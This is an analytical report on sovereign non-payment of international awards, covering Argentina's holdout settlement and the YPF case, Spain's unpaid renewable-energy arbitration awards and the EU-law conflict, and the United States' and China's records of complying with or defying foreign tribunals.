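NML received $2.28 billion, about 3.7 times the face value of its bonds, which press reports in 2016 put at about $617 million. If the payment was 75% of the full claim, the claim was about $3 billion, so interest had multiplied the original debt nearly fivefold. *How Hedge Funds Held Argentina for Ransom*, an essay by Guzman and Joseph Stiglitz, puts what NML paid for the bonds at about $177 million, a thirteenth of what it received. The $177 million excludes the cost of a decade of litigation, but Argentina also paid the funds $325 million towards their legal fees.

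The treaty investors had accepted the same percentage in 2013, but NML got cash and had a much larger claim for each dollar originally owed. Other holdouts received less; those who took Argentina's basic offer in 2016 got 150% of the face value of their bonds.

The creditors who had accepted the exchange ended up with more than 25 to 29 cents, because the new bonds paid interest for years and came with securities that paid extra when the economy grew. Cruces and Samples calculate that by the time of the settlement talks, the claim of a holdout who had won a judgment in 2008 was still worth about twice as much on paper as the 2005 offer. Legal costs and the 25% discount reduced that advantage, and the holdout had spent over a decade at risk of getting nothing.

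### The YPF judgment

The same courts have since overturned a much larger judgment against Argentina. In 2012 Argentina expropriated 51% of the oil company YPF. Two former minority shareholders, Petersen and Eton Park, sued in New York, funded by the litigation funder Burford Capital. They based their case on YPF's bylaws, so the $16.1 billion they won in 2023 was a court judgment, not a treaty award. On 27 March 2026 the Second Circuit reversed it by two votes to one, holding that Argentine expropriation law ruled out such claims and that the bylaws were not a contract supporting these damages, according to MercoPress' *Argentina awaits the Supreme Court after the YPF case is closed* (2026). The court also cancelled an order for Argentina to hand over its YPF shares. Punto Biz's *Juicio YPF* (2026) reports that the court refused a rehearing in June and that the shareholders petitioned the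 US Supreme Court on 30 September. iProfesional's *Juicio por YPF* (2026) reports that Argentina has asked the justices to reject the petition. Burford has also begun proceedings at ICSID, so the dispute could still produce a treaty award.

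## Spain: a wealthy democracy that says EU law forbids it to pay

Between 2010 and 2014 Spain cut the subsidies it had promised to renewable energy producers, and it has since lost about thirty arbitrations to foreign investors. It owes them nearly €2.4 billion and is known to have paid only one award, for €32 million. Spain says EU law forbids it to pay. The EU's highest court has held that investors from one member state cannot take another member state to arbitration, and the European Commission regards the compensation as an illegal subsidy. Courts in Australia, England and the United States have enforced the awards anyway, but courts inside the EU have to follow EU law.

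### The promise and the cuts

In 2007 Spain offered solar and wind producers fixed prices well above the market rate for most of a plant's life. Investors built far more solar capacity than the government had planned for. Spain did not let electricity bills rise enough to cover the cost, and by 2013 the electricity system had run up a debt of more than €25 billion.

The government first limited how many hours a year solar plants could earn the higher price. In 2013 it replaced the fixed prices with a formula meant to give each plant a return of about 7.4% before tax over its lifetime. It applied the formula to existing plants and counted their past earnings, so a plant that had done well early on could lose most of its subsidy. Spain said it had to close the deficit and hold down bills, while investors called the changes retroactive (Grace 2026, *Multi-billion euro renewable arbitration claims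 linked to air navigation revenues in Spain*).

The investors had a fair grievance, because Spain changed the terms once the plants were built and could not be moved. But the original terms were very generous, and several tribunals held that investors could expect only a reasonable return, not the 2007 prices for decades.

Investors who sued in Spain's own courts lost in virtually all cases, according to Silván and Manzanedo (2025) in *Investor-State Arbitration 2025*, a guide published by Chambers. Foreign owners could instead bring arbitration claims under the Energy Charter Treaty. Spain gave notice in April 2024 that it was leaving the treaty, but its withdrawal does not affect pending cases or existing awards.

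### What Spain owes and what it has paid

Spain owes €2.367 billion, including interest and legal costs, according to *La UE tumba la excusa de Sánchez para seguir impagando los laudos* (Sánchez de la Cruz, 2026). *España pierde en Singapur la batalla por los 291 millones* (Economía Digital, 2026) reports that the affected companies count 27 unpaid awards, worth about €1.75 billion before interest and costs, so these have added roughly €600 million. The finance ministry expects the bill to reach €3 billion, according to *Hacienda asume que la factura de los laudos renovables seguirá escalando* (Sánchez de la Cruz, 2026).

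Spain got one €128 million award annulled because an arbitrator had not disclosed his relationship with an expert. The investors began a second arbitration and won €262 million (Simson, 2025, *Energy Investors Win €262M In Renewed Fight With Spain*).

Spain's only known payment came in June 2025. It paid about €32 million (€23.5 million plus interest) on an award that the Japanese engineering company JGC had won in 2021, according to Chambers. By then, an American fund, Blasket Renewable Investments, owned the award. Law360's *Spain Pays $27M Renewable Energy Incentive Scheme Award* describes the payment as apparently the first of its kind. JGC's nationality may help explain the payment, since the EU rulings against arbitration between member states do not cover a Japanese investor. But Spain was still fighting another Japanese company's award more than a year later.

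### Why EU law rules out the arbitrations

When a court in a member state is unsure what EU law means, it can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union, which keeps the law the same in every country. An investment tribunal cannot do this, and national courts review its award only on narrow grounds, so its mistakes about EU law could go uncorrected.

In *Achmea* (2018), which concerned a Dutch insurer's claim against Slovakia, the Court of Justice held that two EU member states cannot agree by treaty to arbitrate disputes between one state and an investor from the other. In *Komstroy* (2021) it applied the same rule to the Energy Charter Treaty. On this view, Spain's offer to arbitrate under that treaty never extended to a Dutch or Luxembourg company, and a tribunal that accepted a claim from one had no jurisdiction.

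*Komstroy* was an odd case for deciding this, because the dispute was between a Ukrainian company and Moldova, neither of them in the EU. It reached the Court of Justice only because the arbitration had its seat in Paris. The treaty's text also contains no exception for claims within the EU. But the Court of Justice is the final authority on EU law, and its rulings normally apply to existing treaties as well as later ones.

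Courts in member states have followed it. According to Chambers, a Swedish appeal court declared the Foresight award against Spain invalid for this reason. The award could be challenged in an EU country's courts because Foresight had arbitrated in Stockholm, outside the ICSID system.

### Why the Commission calls the awards state aid

Spain's second argument is that paying an award would amount to subsidising the investor, and a member state may not subsidise a company without the Commission's approval. The Commission reasons that if a tribunal orders a state to compensate an investor for a lost subsidy, the investor ends up with the subsidy after all.

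The European Commission applied EU state aid rules to an award that ordered Spain to pay the investor Antin €101 million, plus interest and costs. Spain had notified the Commission of the award, as EU law requires for planned aid. In March 2025 the Commission decided that Spain must not pay the award, and must recover the money if Antin collected it elsewhere.

This argument applies more broadly than *Komstroy* because it does not depend on the investor's nationality. Euronews' *EU Commission to defend Spain in €106m US energy lawsuit* (2026) appears to concern an award won by Eurus, a Japanese company.

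A government that pays does take a risk. In July 2026 the Commission began investigating whether Romania could pay €42 million to ten solar investors who had won under the same treaty (Micheletti, 2026, *EU probes Romanian payout in green energy arbitration case*).

An older Romanian case may soon change the law on this point. In 2013 the Micula brothers and their companies won about €178 million after Romania ended a programme of tax incentives early. The Commission ruled in 2015 that the payment was illegal aid and that Romania had to recover it. The EU's General Court annulled that decision in 2019 because Romania had withdrawn the incentives before it joined the EU. The Court of Justice reversed the General Court's ruling in 2022, holding that the relevant date was when the investors' right to compensation arose, as Wolters Kluwer's *Yet Another Chapter in the Micula Saga* explains.

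The General Court then sided with the Commission in October 2024. It held that damages fall outside the state-aid rules only if they compensate for a public authority's unlawful act and are unrelated to unpaid aid, according to Lexxion's *Compensation for Non-payment of State Aid Can Constitute State Aid*. Almost no renewable energy award could pass that test, since the investors' loss consists of subsidies they did not get.

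On 19 November 2026 Athanasios Rantos, an advocate general who advises the Court of Justice, proposed annulling the part of the 2015 decision that treated the compensation as aid. Sánchez de la Cruz reports that Rantos distinguishes between giving a company an advantage and repairing harm that a state caused by breaking its obligations. This seems the better view, because otherwise a state could promise a subsidy, withdraw it, and then cite the withdrawal as the reason it cannot pay damages. But the Commission has a fair answer where the original subsidy was illegal, because a company should not be able to get through arbitration what it could never lawfully have received. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled and does not have to follow Rantos.

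### The investors' reply

The investors rely mainly on the ICSID Convention. When Spain chose to join it, it promised every other member that it would honour awards. EU countries can change their obligations to one another, but they cannot release themselves from a promise they also made to Australia, Japan and the United States. The investors say that if EU law now conflicts with that promise, that is a matter between Spain and the EU and does not excuse Spain from paying.

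Spain gave its "unconditional consent" to arbitration in the Energy Charter Treaty. The brief in NextEra's *Kingdom of Spain v Blasket Renewable Investments LLC et al* (2026) argues that Spain cannot use EU law to go back on that agreement.

The dispute is hard to end because no court that has heard it has authority over both EU law and the ICSID Convention. The Court of Justice interprets EU law, but its view does not bind American or Australian judges applying the convention. The International Court of Justice could decide what the convention requires, but only if one of the convention's member states brought a case against another, and no government has done so over these awards.

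### Australia and England

In 2025, the Federal Court of Australia ordered Spain to pay more than €469 million, plus interest and costs, on four awards. The largest, for €290.6 million, belonged to NextEra, an American energy company that had invested through Dutch subsidiaries. The court rejected Spain's claim to immunity and the European Commission's attempt to intervene, Chambers reports.

English courts first considered the EU law objection in the Micula case. In 2020, while EU law still applied in Britain, the UK Supreme Court held that it did not displace the country's duty to enforce ICSID awards, because Britain had taken on that duty before joining the European Communities and owed it to states outside them. In 2023 the High Court applied similar reasoning to Spain and held that *Achmea* and *Komstroy* could not change Britain's obligations to other countries under the ICSID Convention.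 In March 2026 the Supreme Court rejected Spain's claim to immunity from jurisdiction.

Singapore's courts have also ruled against Spain, rejecting its appeal over the NextEra award in October 2026, according to El Español's *Singapur rechaza recurso de España y confirma indemnización de 291 millones* (2026).

### The United States

American judges disagreed at first. One judge in Washington accepted that Spain had never formed an arbitration agreement with EU investors, while others let the investors proceed, as AGG's *Sovereign immunity in flux* recounts. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the investors in August 2024. It treated Spain's objection as a question about the scope of an arbitration agreement, not whether one existed. The same distinction later helped the Crimea creditors.

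Spain asked the US Supreme Court to review the decision in May 2025, and that October the justices asked the US government for its opinion. The government's brief, filed in May 2026, called the D.C. Circuit's application of the immunity statute "incorrect" but advised against hearing the case because the issues were "unlikely to make a difference", according to Mealey's *United States Says High Court Need Not Review Intra-EU Arbitration Against Spain* (2026). The Kingdom of Spain (2026) replied that the government had agreed Spain was entitled to have an American court decide afresh whether a valid agreement existed. Blasket Renewable Investments (2026) quoted the government's view that Spain would probably lose even on its own reading of the law.

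The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 29 June 2026. Refusing a case does not mean the Court agrees with the lower court's decision, and Spain plans to keep fighting in the lower courts on the points the government raised, according to Law360's *Spain To Seek 2nd Chance In Award Enforcement Cases*.

In September a judge in Washington entered judgment for more than €106 million on the Eurus award. Four more judgments there, worth €98.1 million together, brought the total to thirteen by early October, according to El Español's *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España* (2026). Economía Digital's *España suma cuatro nuevas condenas en EEUU* (2026) puts the enforceable debt at about €935 million, around 40% of everything Spain owes on the awards.

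### The search for Spanish property

The creditors' most promising target was Spain's share of the charges that Eurocontrol, an international organisation based in Brussels, collects from airlines that cross European airspace. Eurocontrol passes this share to Enaire, the state-owned company that runs Spanish air traffic control. Blasket persuaded a Belgian judge to let it attach €75.7 million of the money before Eurocontrol paid it to Enaire.

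In October 2026 a Belgian court cancelled the authorisation for the attachment and declared enforcement of the awards unlawful, according to Europa Press' *Justicia belga anula embargo de Blasket contra España* (2026). Economía Digital's *España logra una victoria judicial en Bélgica por los laudos renovables* (2026) reports that Spain will recover the full sum. Presumably the court relied on EU law, which binds Belgian judges. Even without EU law, Blasket would have faced difficult questions about whether Enaire's money belonged to Spain and whether air traffic control is a commercial activity. German courts had ruled against Sedelmayer on the second question when he pursued Russia's overflight fees.

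In the United States, creditors registered a judgment against Spain in the places where its football team was due to play in the 2026 World Cup (Economía Digital, *Los acreedores de laudos renovables registran una sentencia contra España*, 2026). Registering a judgment in another federal district lets a creditor pursue property there. The team belongs to a football federation, not the state, so the creditors probably expected more publicity than money. They offered to suspend enforcement if Spain posted a bond with the American courts, but Spain refused (Economía Digital, *España rechaza la tregua judicial de los acreedores de laudos renovables*, 2026).

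No creditor is known to have sold any Spanish state property in the United States. El Español's *EEUU embarga a España* (September 2026) says in its headline that the United States is seizing Spain's assets, but its summary says only that investors could now attach them.

### The trade in awards

Many of the original investors have sold their awards rather than keep waiting for payment. Blasket has bought several, including those of JGC and Eurus. The seller gets cash immediately, usually much less than the award's face value, and the buyer takes over the litigation and keeps whatever it collects. A specialist fund can use the same lawyers and research into Spanish property for every award it holds. It also has no wind farms in Spain, so it doesn't need to stay on good terms with the government.

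The EU's rules may give European investors another reason to sell their awards. If the Commission orders Spain to recover a payment as illegal aid, Spain can collect more easily from a company with assets in the EU than from an American fund. It is less clear whether the Commission could recover the sale price from the original investor.

An English ruling has made it harder to trade ICSID awards. In 2019 two investors, OperaFund and Schwab, won about €30 million from Spain at ICSID. They registered the award in England in 2021 and assigned it to Blasket in 2024. On 2 November 2026 the Court of Appeal held that Blasket could not take their place, as WilmerHale's *Court of Appeal Rules that ICSID Awards Cannot be Assigned or Enforced* (2026) explains.

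Neither the ICSID Convention nor the Energy Charter Treaty mentions assignment, so the judges turned to customary international law. They found no rule that lets the holder of a treaty right transfer it without the consent of the state that owes the obligation. Blasket said it had simply bought a debt. The court replied that the duty to pay an ICSID award comes from the convention, which gives the right to enforce only to a party to the arbitration. It also worried that assignment would let companies enforce treaty rights when their nationality would have barred them from bringing the claim.

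That last concern is not very persuasive after an award, because the tribunal has already decided that the original investors qualified for protection, and Spain owes the same amount whoever receives it. WilmerHale notes that courts elsewhere have been more pragmatic, and American judges have entered judgments directly in Blasket's favour. The English ruling appears to cover only ICSID awards. A fund can presumably work around it by leaving the case in the seller's name and taking the proceeds under a contract, but it then depends on the seller to keep cooperating.

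### Why Spain can hold out

Spain could easily afford to pay, since the whole debt is about 0.14% of its annual economic output. Spain also has far more ordinary commercial interests abroad than Russia does, and no sanctions prevent creditors from pursuing them.

Much of this property is of little use to the creditors. State-owned companies hold some of the most valuable parts. For example, the airport operator Aena, in which state-owned Enaire has a 51% stake, controls London's Luton airport, but a creditor of Spain would have to prove that Aena is the state's alter ego. Creditors can win in Washington, Sydney and London, but much of the remaining property is in other EU countries, Spain's closest trading partners, whose courts will not enforce the awards.

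EU law could also make paying an award legally riskier for a Spanish minister than waiting. If Spain paid an award that the Commission regards as illegal aid, it would have to recover the money from the investor or face proceedings at the Court of Justice. Argentina, by contrast, got rid of the injunction and could borrow abroad again when it paid its bondholders.

The creditors, who have an interest in a large estimate, argue that Spain's refusal to pay is indirectly costing it billions of euros on top of the awards, according to ECOticias' *Los impagos a las renovables abren una factura millonaria* (2026). Spain still borrows normally, and lenders can see that it is withholding payment from one group of creditors whom the EU has told it not to pay. Its reputation for honouring other debts is therefore much less at risk than Argentina's was after a general default.

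Spain's refusal to pay is partly its own choice, not just the result of conflicting rules. It has argued for the EU's position in court after court, and a government that wanted to pay could at least have posted the bond its creditors asked for while waiting for the EU Court of Justice to rule. If the court follows Rantos, Spain will lose its main argument against paying Japanese and other non-European investors. It could still rely on *Komstroy* against investors from other member states, and Belgian courts could still release the money that Eurocontrol collects.

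## The United States and China before foreign tribunals

The United States has never lost an investment treaty claim. China has lost one, for about $26 million plus interest, and is not known to have paid. Because they have lost so rarely, their responses to other rulings are better evidence of how they behave after a defeat. The United States has paid several international awards and settlements, some of them to Iran, but it has defied judgments about its use of force and its criminal courts. China completely rejected the 2016 South China Sea award. Missouri is not known to have collected any of the default judgment of about $24 billion that it won against China in an American court in 2025.

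### The count of treaty claims

UNCTAD's *United States of America* lists 24 treaty claims against the United States up to March 2026. UNCTAD's *China* lists eight against China up to July 2026, along with one against Taiwan. Together the two countries account for about 2% of known cases worldwide.

| Outcome | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| State won | 11 | 3 |
| Investor won | 0 | 1 |
| Settled | 4 | 1 |
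| Discontinued | 4 | 1 |
| Pending | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 8 |

Canadian companies brought most of the cases against the United States, under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Canada and Mexico, the other two members, did worse than the United States. According to Freshfields, a law firm, Canada faced 44 NAFTA claims by July 2020, lost or settled ten of them and paid $263 million in damages. Mexico faced 33, lost five and paid $205 million. At Mexico's rate, the United States would have lost about three of the 22 claims it faced.

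Some claimants did gain by settling. Three Canadian lumber companies ended their cases as part of a 2006 trade agreement, under which the United States refunded more than $4 billion in import duties to Canadian producers. TransCanada, a pipeline company, dropped a $15 billion claim in 2017 after President Donald Trump approved the Keystone XL pipeline, which his predecessor had rejected.

President Joe Biden revoked that approval in 2021, and the company claimed $15 billion again. In 2024 a majority of the tribunal declined jurisdiction because NAFTA had ended before the revocation. Alberta's petroleum agency has a similar claim for 1.3 billion Canadian dollars. The United States has objected to jurisdiction in that case too, in the U.S. Department of State's *The United States of America's Reply on Its Preliminary Objections* (2025).

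### Loewen: how the United States nearly lost

The United States came closest to losing in a case brought by Loewen, a Canadian funeral home company. A local competitor, Jeremiah O'Keefe, had sued Loewen in Mississippi over contracts worth a few million dollars. O'Keefe's lawyers presented the case to the jury as a contest between a local war veteran and a greedy foreigner, and the judge let them. In 1995 the jury awarded O'Keefe $500 million, most of it in punitive damages.

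Loewen could appeal, but Mississippi's rules required a bond of 125% of the judgment, or $625 million, to stop O'Keefe from collecting during the appeal. The state's courts refused to lower the bond. Loewen settled for $175 million and in 1998 brought a NAFTA claim for $725 million.

The arbitrators called the trial "a disgrace" and thought that it fell below the minimum standard that international law requires. They still dismissed the claim in June 2003, for two reasons:

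- A state is responsible for an unjust trial only if its higher courts have had a chance to correct it. Loewen had not shown that it had no reasonable alternative to settling, such as asking the US Supreme Court to intervene.
- Loewen had gone bankrupt during the arbitration and reorganised as an American company. It transferred the NAFTA claim to a new Canadian company that had no other business, but the arbitrators held that the real claimant was now American and could not sue its own country.

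The second reason is hard to reconcile with the Yukos awards, in which the tribunal looked only at where the claimants were registered and disregarded their Russian owners. The treaties differ, but the Loewen arbitrators also chose a demanding rule that requires a claimant to remain foreign until the case ends.

Abner Mikva, the former judge whom the United States had appointed as an arbitrator, later recalled that American officials had warned him that losing the case could mean losing NAFTA. His account suggests that officials doubted whether Congress would tolerate a large award against the United States, especially if the arbitrators had second-guessed an American jury. It does not prove that the warning affected the result, since the tribunal was unanimous and no similar conversation with the other two members has been reported.

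Because the United States has won every decided case, nobody knows whether it would pay a treaty award of several billion dollars.

### Judgments that the United States did not obey

In June 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states, ruled that the United States had violated international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. It ordered the United States to stop and to pay compensation, with the amount to be settled later.

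The United States walked out of Nicaragua's case against it at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in January 1985, after the court decided that it had jurisdiction. Later that year it withdrew its general consent to be sued there. The UN Charter lets the winner of an ICJ case ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, but the United States, a permanent member, vetoed the resolution calling for compliance. Nicaragua dropped the case in 1991, after voters had replaced the government that brought it with one that wanted American aid. The United States never paid compensation under the judgment.

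*Medellín v. Texas* shows that domestic law can also block an international judgment, even one the president accepts. In 2004 the ICJ found that American police had failed to tell 51 Mexicans facing the death penalty that they could contact their consulate, and that American courts had to review their cases. President George W. Bush accepted the judgment and told state courts to carry it out, but Texas refused. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled for Texas, six to three. It held that the UN Charter's promise to comply with ICJ judgments commits the political branches to act, but that American judges cannot enforce those judgments until Congress passes a law, and that the president cannot make that law alone. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the 51, that August.

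So a president may want to comply and be unable to. Holders of treaty awards are in a better position than Medellín was, because Congress has passed laws requiring federal courts to enforce awards under both the ICSID and New York Conventions. The Supreme Court cited the ICSID statute as an example of how Congress gives an international decision domestic force. Investors have used these laws against other governments, but no one has tested whether an investor could use them to make the US Treasury pay.

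A more recent ICJ judgment is closer to an investor award. Victims of terrorism had used the special American rule for such claims to collect their judgments against Iran from Iranian state companies. In March 2023 the ICJ held that this violated a 1955 treaty between the two countries and that the United States owed Iran compensation. It gave them two years to agree on an amount before either could ask the court to set one. The United States is not known to have paid. The court also ruled that it had no jurisdiction over the largest sum in dispute, about $1.75 billion belonging to Iran's central bank.

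### What the United States has paid

The United States has paid for expropriating foreign investors at least once, although the investors' government brought the claim. In 1917 it requisitioned ships that American yards were building for Norwegian owners. In 1922 a tribunal in The Hague ordered it to pay Norway about $12 million. The American arbitrator refused to attend when the tribunal delivered the award, and the State Department said it would not treat the decision as a precedent, but the United States paid within months.

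The United States has also paid Iran, with which it has had no diplomatic relations since 1980. The two governments set up a claims tribunal in The Hague in 1981 to settle the disputes left by the Iranian revolution. Iran financed a security account for American claimants, while the United States only promised to pay what it owed. In May 1987 the United States returned about $450 million of Iran's money after the tribunal ruled that it had to. In 1991 it paid $278 million to settle claims over undelivered weapons. In January 2016 it paid $1.7 billion to settle another arms claim, returning $400 million that Iran had paid before the revolution and adding about $1.3 billion in interest.

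Iran had no practical way to seize American property for these sums, but the United States had other reasons to pay. American companies were collecting more than $2 billion through the same tribunal, and the 2016 settlement came while the two countries were carrying out a nuclear agreement and exchanging prisoners. The Obama administration said the United States might have owed more if the tribunal had decided the case.

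### China's one loss

China has faced few claims partly because many of its older investment treaties let an investor go to arbitration only over the amount of compensation for an expropriation. A tribunal may then have no power to decide whether an expropriation took place. If China denies that it expropriated anything, the investor has to win that argument in a Chinese court first. Law360's *Split Tribunal Rejects Singaporean Miners' Claims Against China* (2023) reports that two Singaporean companies lost on this point after China closed their phosphate mines to create a giant panda reserve. One of the three arbitrators dissented, and tribunals have disagreed about how to read these clauses.

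A German food company, Hela Schwarz, got further under a more modern treaty. It claimed about €90 million after a Chinese city evicted it and demolished its buildings. The tribunal accepted jurisdiction but rejected the claim in December 2025, remarking that it was not a "municipal zoning" authority, according to Mealey's *Tribunal Finds Jurisdiction, Rejects German Investor's 90M Euro Claim Against China* (2026).

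Jason Yu Song is the only investor to have won an investment arbitration against China. He is a British citizen who held shares in a company with land rights in Shaanxi province. On 24 January 2025 a tribunal seated in Geneva ordered China to pay him $26,045,613.90 plus interest for expropriating them. With interest and costs, the award was worth over $60 million by the end of 2025, according to HFW's *Forum shopping, illegality and state resistance*.

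China fought hard but used the procedures open to any losing party. It appeared before the arbitrators and asked them to reconsider their decision on jurisdiction, then hired Swiss lawyers to challenge that decision twice in the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. In the first challenge, China alleged that Song had become British in order to sue. The court dismissed that challenge in April 2025, partly because China had missed a 90-day deadline.

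In its second challenge, China relied on a criminal judgment that a court in Shaanxi had issued in June 2024, during the arbitration. CMS's *Swiss Federal Supreme Court dismisses second Challenge to Award under China-UK BIT* explains that the Swiss judges were willing in principle to consider a foreign criminal judgment. But this one showed only that one of four share transfers, covering 10% of the shareholding, had been illegal, which was not enough to undermine the tribunal's jurisdiction. A state that can obtain a criminal conviction from its own courts during an arbitration has an advantage over the investor, even if it does not threaten anyone with penalties as Russia did in the Wintershall case.

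China also challenged the final award, and that case was still pending in December 2025. If China loses and refuses to pay, its courts are unlikely to enforce the award. China belongs to the New York Convention, but a 1987 notice from its Supreme People's Court excludes awards in disputes between foreign investors and the host government from enforcement under it. Song would have to find commercial property that the Chinese state owns abroad.

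China now has some reason to want states to pay arbitration awards. UNCTAD lists many claims by Chinese investors against other governments, including Huawei's claim against Sweden for about $569 million and a $3.5 billion claim against Ukraine over an aircraft engine maker. The Chinese company Zhongshan Fucheng won $55.7 million from Nigeria in 2021 and had three Nigerian government jets seized in France in 2024. Ignoring the Geneva award would be awkward for China while its companies use the same kind of award to seize other states' assets.

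The Chinese government has paid expropriated foreigners before, though no tribunal ordered it to. After the 1949 revolution, it took American property that a US claims commission valued at about $197 million. In 1979, as the two countries were opening normal trade relations, it agreed to pay $80.5 million, or 41% of that value. The United States released a similar amount of frozen Chinese property under the same agreement.

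### From absolute immunity to the 2024 law

For decades China held that a state is immune from foreign courts even when it trades, a position known as absolute immunity. In 1982 a federal court in Alabama nonetheless ordered China to pay $41.3 million on railway bonds that the imperial government had issued in 1911. China had refused to take part in the case, and its leaders complained directly to the US government. On American advice, China eventually hired lawyers, who got the judgment set aside in 1984 because the US immunity statute of 1976 did not apply to such old debts.

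China's doctrine also protected other governments in Hong Kong. FG Hemisphere, an American fund, had bought two arbitral awards against the Democratic Republic of Congo over an unpaid power project. It tried to intercept more than $100 million in fees that Chinese state companies owed Congo for mining rights. It succeeded for a time because a Hong Kong appeal court applied the exception for commercial dealings that the territory had inherited from English law.

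China's foreign ministry wrote to the courts three times to say that limiting foreign states' immunity conflicted with national policy. In June 2011 Hong Kong's highest court ruled three to two that the territory could not give foreign states less immunity than the rest of China did. Sir Anthony Mason, the Australian judge who had presided over the Loewen tribunal, was in the majority. The court then asked the Standing Committee of China's legislature, for the first time, to confirm its reading of Hong Kong's constitution. The committee did so in August, and FG Hemisphere recovered nothing.

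The doctrine of absolute immunity helped China as a potential defendant, but it became a problem as Chinese banks lent abroad and Chinese builders worked there. If an African government defaulted on a contract with a Chinese company, China's courts could not hear the company's claim. China adopted the Foreign State Immunity Law on 1 September 2023, and it took effect on 1 January 2024. The law brings Chinese law closer to American and British law. Foreign states can no longer claim immunity from suits over their commercial activity. If a state has agreed to arbitrate a commercial or investment dispute, including through a treaty, it also has no immunity from proceedings to recognise the award.

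The rules on execution are stricter. As in Belgium and France, a creditor can take property if the state has expressly consented or has set the property aside for the claim. Otherwise, a creditor can take property only to enforce a Chinese court's ruling, and the property must be in China, be used commercially by the state, and have a connection with the case.

The law separately protects embassy accounts, military property and central bank assets. If FG Hemisphere brought its case under these rules, it could probably get its awards recognised. It might still fail to collect the mining fees, because they had no connection with the power project. The US Act does not require such a connection when a creditor enforces an arbitral award.

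Under the reciprocity clause in Article 21, if another country gives China and its property less immunity than the Chinese law provides, China will treat that country the same way. The foreign ministry can also give Chinese courts its opinion in cases that affect major national interests. These provisions make immunity in China partly a matter of foreign policy. A country that lets a creditor seize Chinese state property must consider that Chinese courts could then let creditors seize its own property in China.

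The law applies to foreign states in Chinese courts and creates no right to collect from China. But China will now find it harder to sustain its old argument, before a judge in London or New York, that international law forbids all suits against states over their trade.

### Missouri's $24 billion judgment

Missouri sued China in April 2020 over losses from the COVID-19 pandemic. The nine defendants included the national government, the Communist Party, the province of Hubei, the city of Wuhan and the Wuhan Institute of Virology. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2022 because of China's immunity. An appeals court revived one claim, that China had manipulated the market by hoarding masks, gowns and gloves, because it regarded the alleged conduct as commercial activity.

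None of the defendants appeared, according to the default judgment in *Missouri v PRC* (2025). The judge accepted Missouri's estimate that it had lost or would lose more than $8 billion, mostly in tax revenue up to 2051, and tripled it under competition law. He entered judgment for more than $24 billion on 7 March 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that China's foreign ministry said the country's handling of the pandemic was outside American jurisdiction and that it did not recognise the ruling.

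The Missouri Attorney General's Office promised to recover "every dollar we can, starting with Chinese-owned assets, including farmland". In November 2025 it asked the US State Department to deliver the judgment to six of the defendants through diplomatic channels, a required step before it could seize anything.

Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025) explains why Missouri will probably find no property it can seize. Farmland owned by a Chinese company is not the property of the Chinese state. A federal appeals court in New York held in 2011 that people with a default judgment against China could not collect it from Chinese state banks. Even if Missouri finds property that the government itself owns, the US Act lets this kind of creditor take it only if China used it for the commercial activity behind the claim, so Missouri would have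 to find an office or bank account in the United States that China had used to hoard masks.

An investor with a treaty award would not face that last requirement, so Missouri's failure does not show that such an investor would also fail. But the investor would still have to find commercial property of the Chinese state itself, or prove that a state company is the state's alter ego, as Crystallex did.

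A second state, Mississippi, won a default judgment against China for more than $25 billion in November 2025. At its hearing, Mississippi pointed to China's $768.6 billion of US government bonds. Those bonds had no connection to masks, and they are immune if the central bank holds them for its own account.

The first of China's two responses was a lawsuit in Wuhan by the city, its virology institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They accuse Missouri and three of its current and former attorneys general of damaging their reputations through abusive litigation, and want an apology and 356.44 billion yuan (about $53 billion), more than twice what Missouri won. The Wuhan court has formally accepted the case, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri* (2026). The immunity law treats the component parts of a foreign state as part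 of that state, and its exception for wrongful acts covers injury and damage to property, not reputation. The plaintiffs presumably rely on the law's reciprocity clause, arguing that a Wuhan court need not respect Missouri's immunity because a court in Missouri did not respect China's.

Experts in international law told the Salina Post (2025) that the suit makes it even less likely that Missouri will collect, and that it could expose American property abroad to retaliation. Missouri probably owns little in China, but American companies own a great deal, so they would have more reason to worry if the two governments started enforcing such judgments.

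The second response was more conventional. At the end of August 2026 Hubei hired an American law firm to overturn the judgment, according to Wong's *China Hires Top U.S. Law Firm* (2026). Missouri says Hubei has waited too long, according to the Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government. That argument may fail, because the one-year limit that American rules set for many objections to a judgment does not apply when a defendant argues that the court never had jurisdiction over it. China successfully used that kind of argument in the railway bond case. It will be harder for Hubei, because an appeals court has already held that the province's immunity does not cover the hoarding claim.

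### Do great powers ignore adverse rulings?

On 11 July 2016 the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison predicted in *The Diplomat* that China would ignore a ruling on the South China Sea due the next day. He argued that all great powers do this, and that no permanent member of the UN Security Council had ever accepted an international court's ruling when it believed the ruling infringed its sovereignty or national security. The Nicaragua case was one of his main examples.

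China behaved as he predicted. It refused to take part in the case, which the Philippines had brought under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The tribunal held that China had no legal basis for the historic rights it claimed over most of the South China Sea. China called the award null and void and has never accepted it. After October 2016, it let Filipino fishermen return to the disputed Scarborough Shoal for a time, as the tribunal's reasoning required. But it did so only after a new Philippine president, seeking better relations, had stopped pressing the award, and its coast guard later drove the fishermen away again.

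Allison's claim is difficult to disprove because of the words "in its own view". Whenever a great power obeys a ruling, he can say that it did not regard its vital interests as at stake. The broader version that people often take from his essay, that great powers ignore rulings against them, is false. Besides the American payments to Norway and Iran, there are these cases:

- Britain, then the strongest naval power in the world, paid the United States $15.5 million in 1873. Arbitrators had found that it had allowed the Confederacy to obtain warships from British yards during the Civil War.
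- France paid New Zealand $7 million and apologised after French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland in 1985. The UN Secretary-General had set those terms at both governments' request.
- The United States withdrew tariffs on steel in December 2003, after losing at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The European Union was about to impose tariffs on $2.2 billion of American goods.
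- China ended its export quotas on rare earths, metals used in electronics and weapons, in 2015 after losing at the WTO. It has since restricted exports again through a licensing system.

The British and French cases are the hardest for Allison to explain, because they concerned a war and a secret service operation. But in both, the government had agreed to let a third party decide that particular dispute, and it then had to pay a sum it could easily afford. As part of the settlement, France had also promised to keep the two captured agents on a Pacific island for three years, but it brought both home early.

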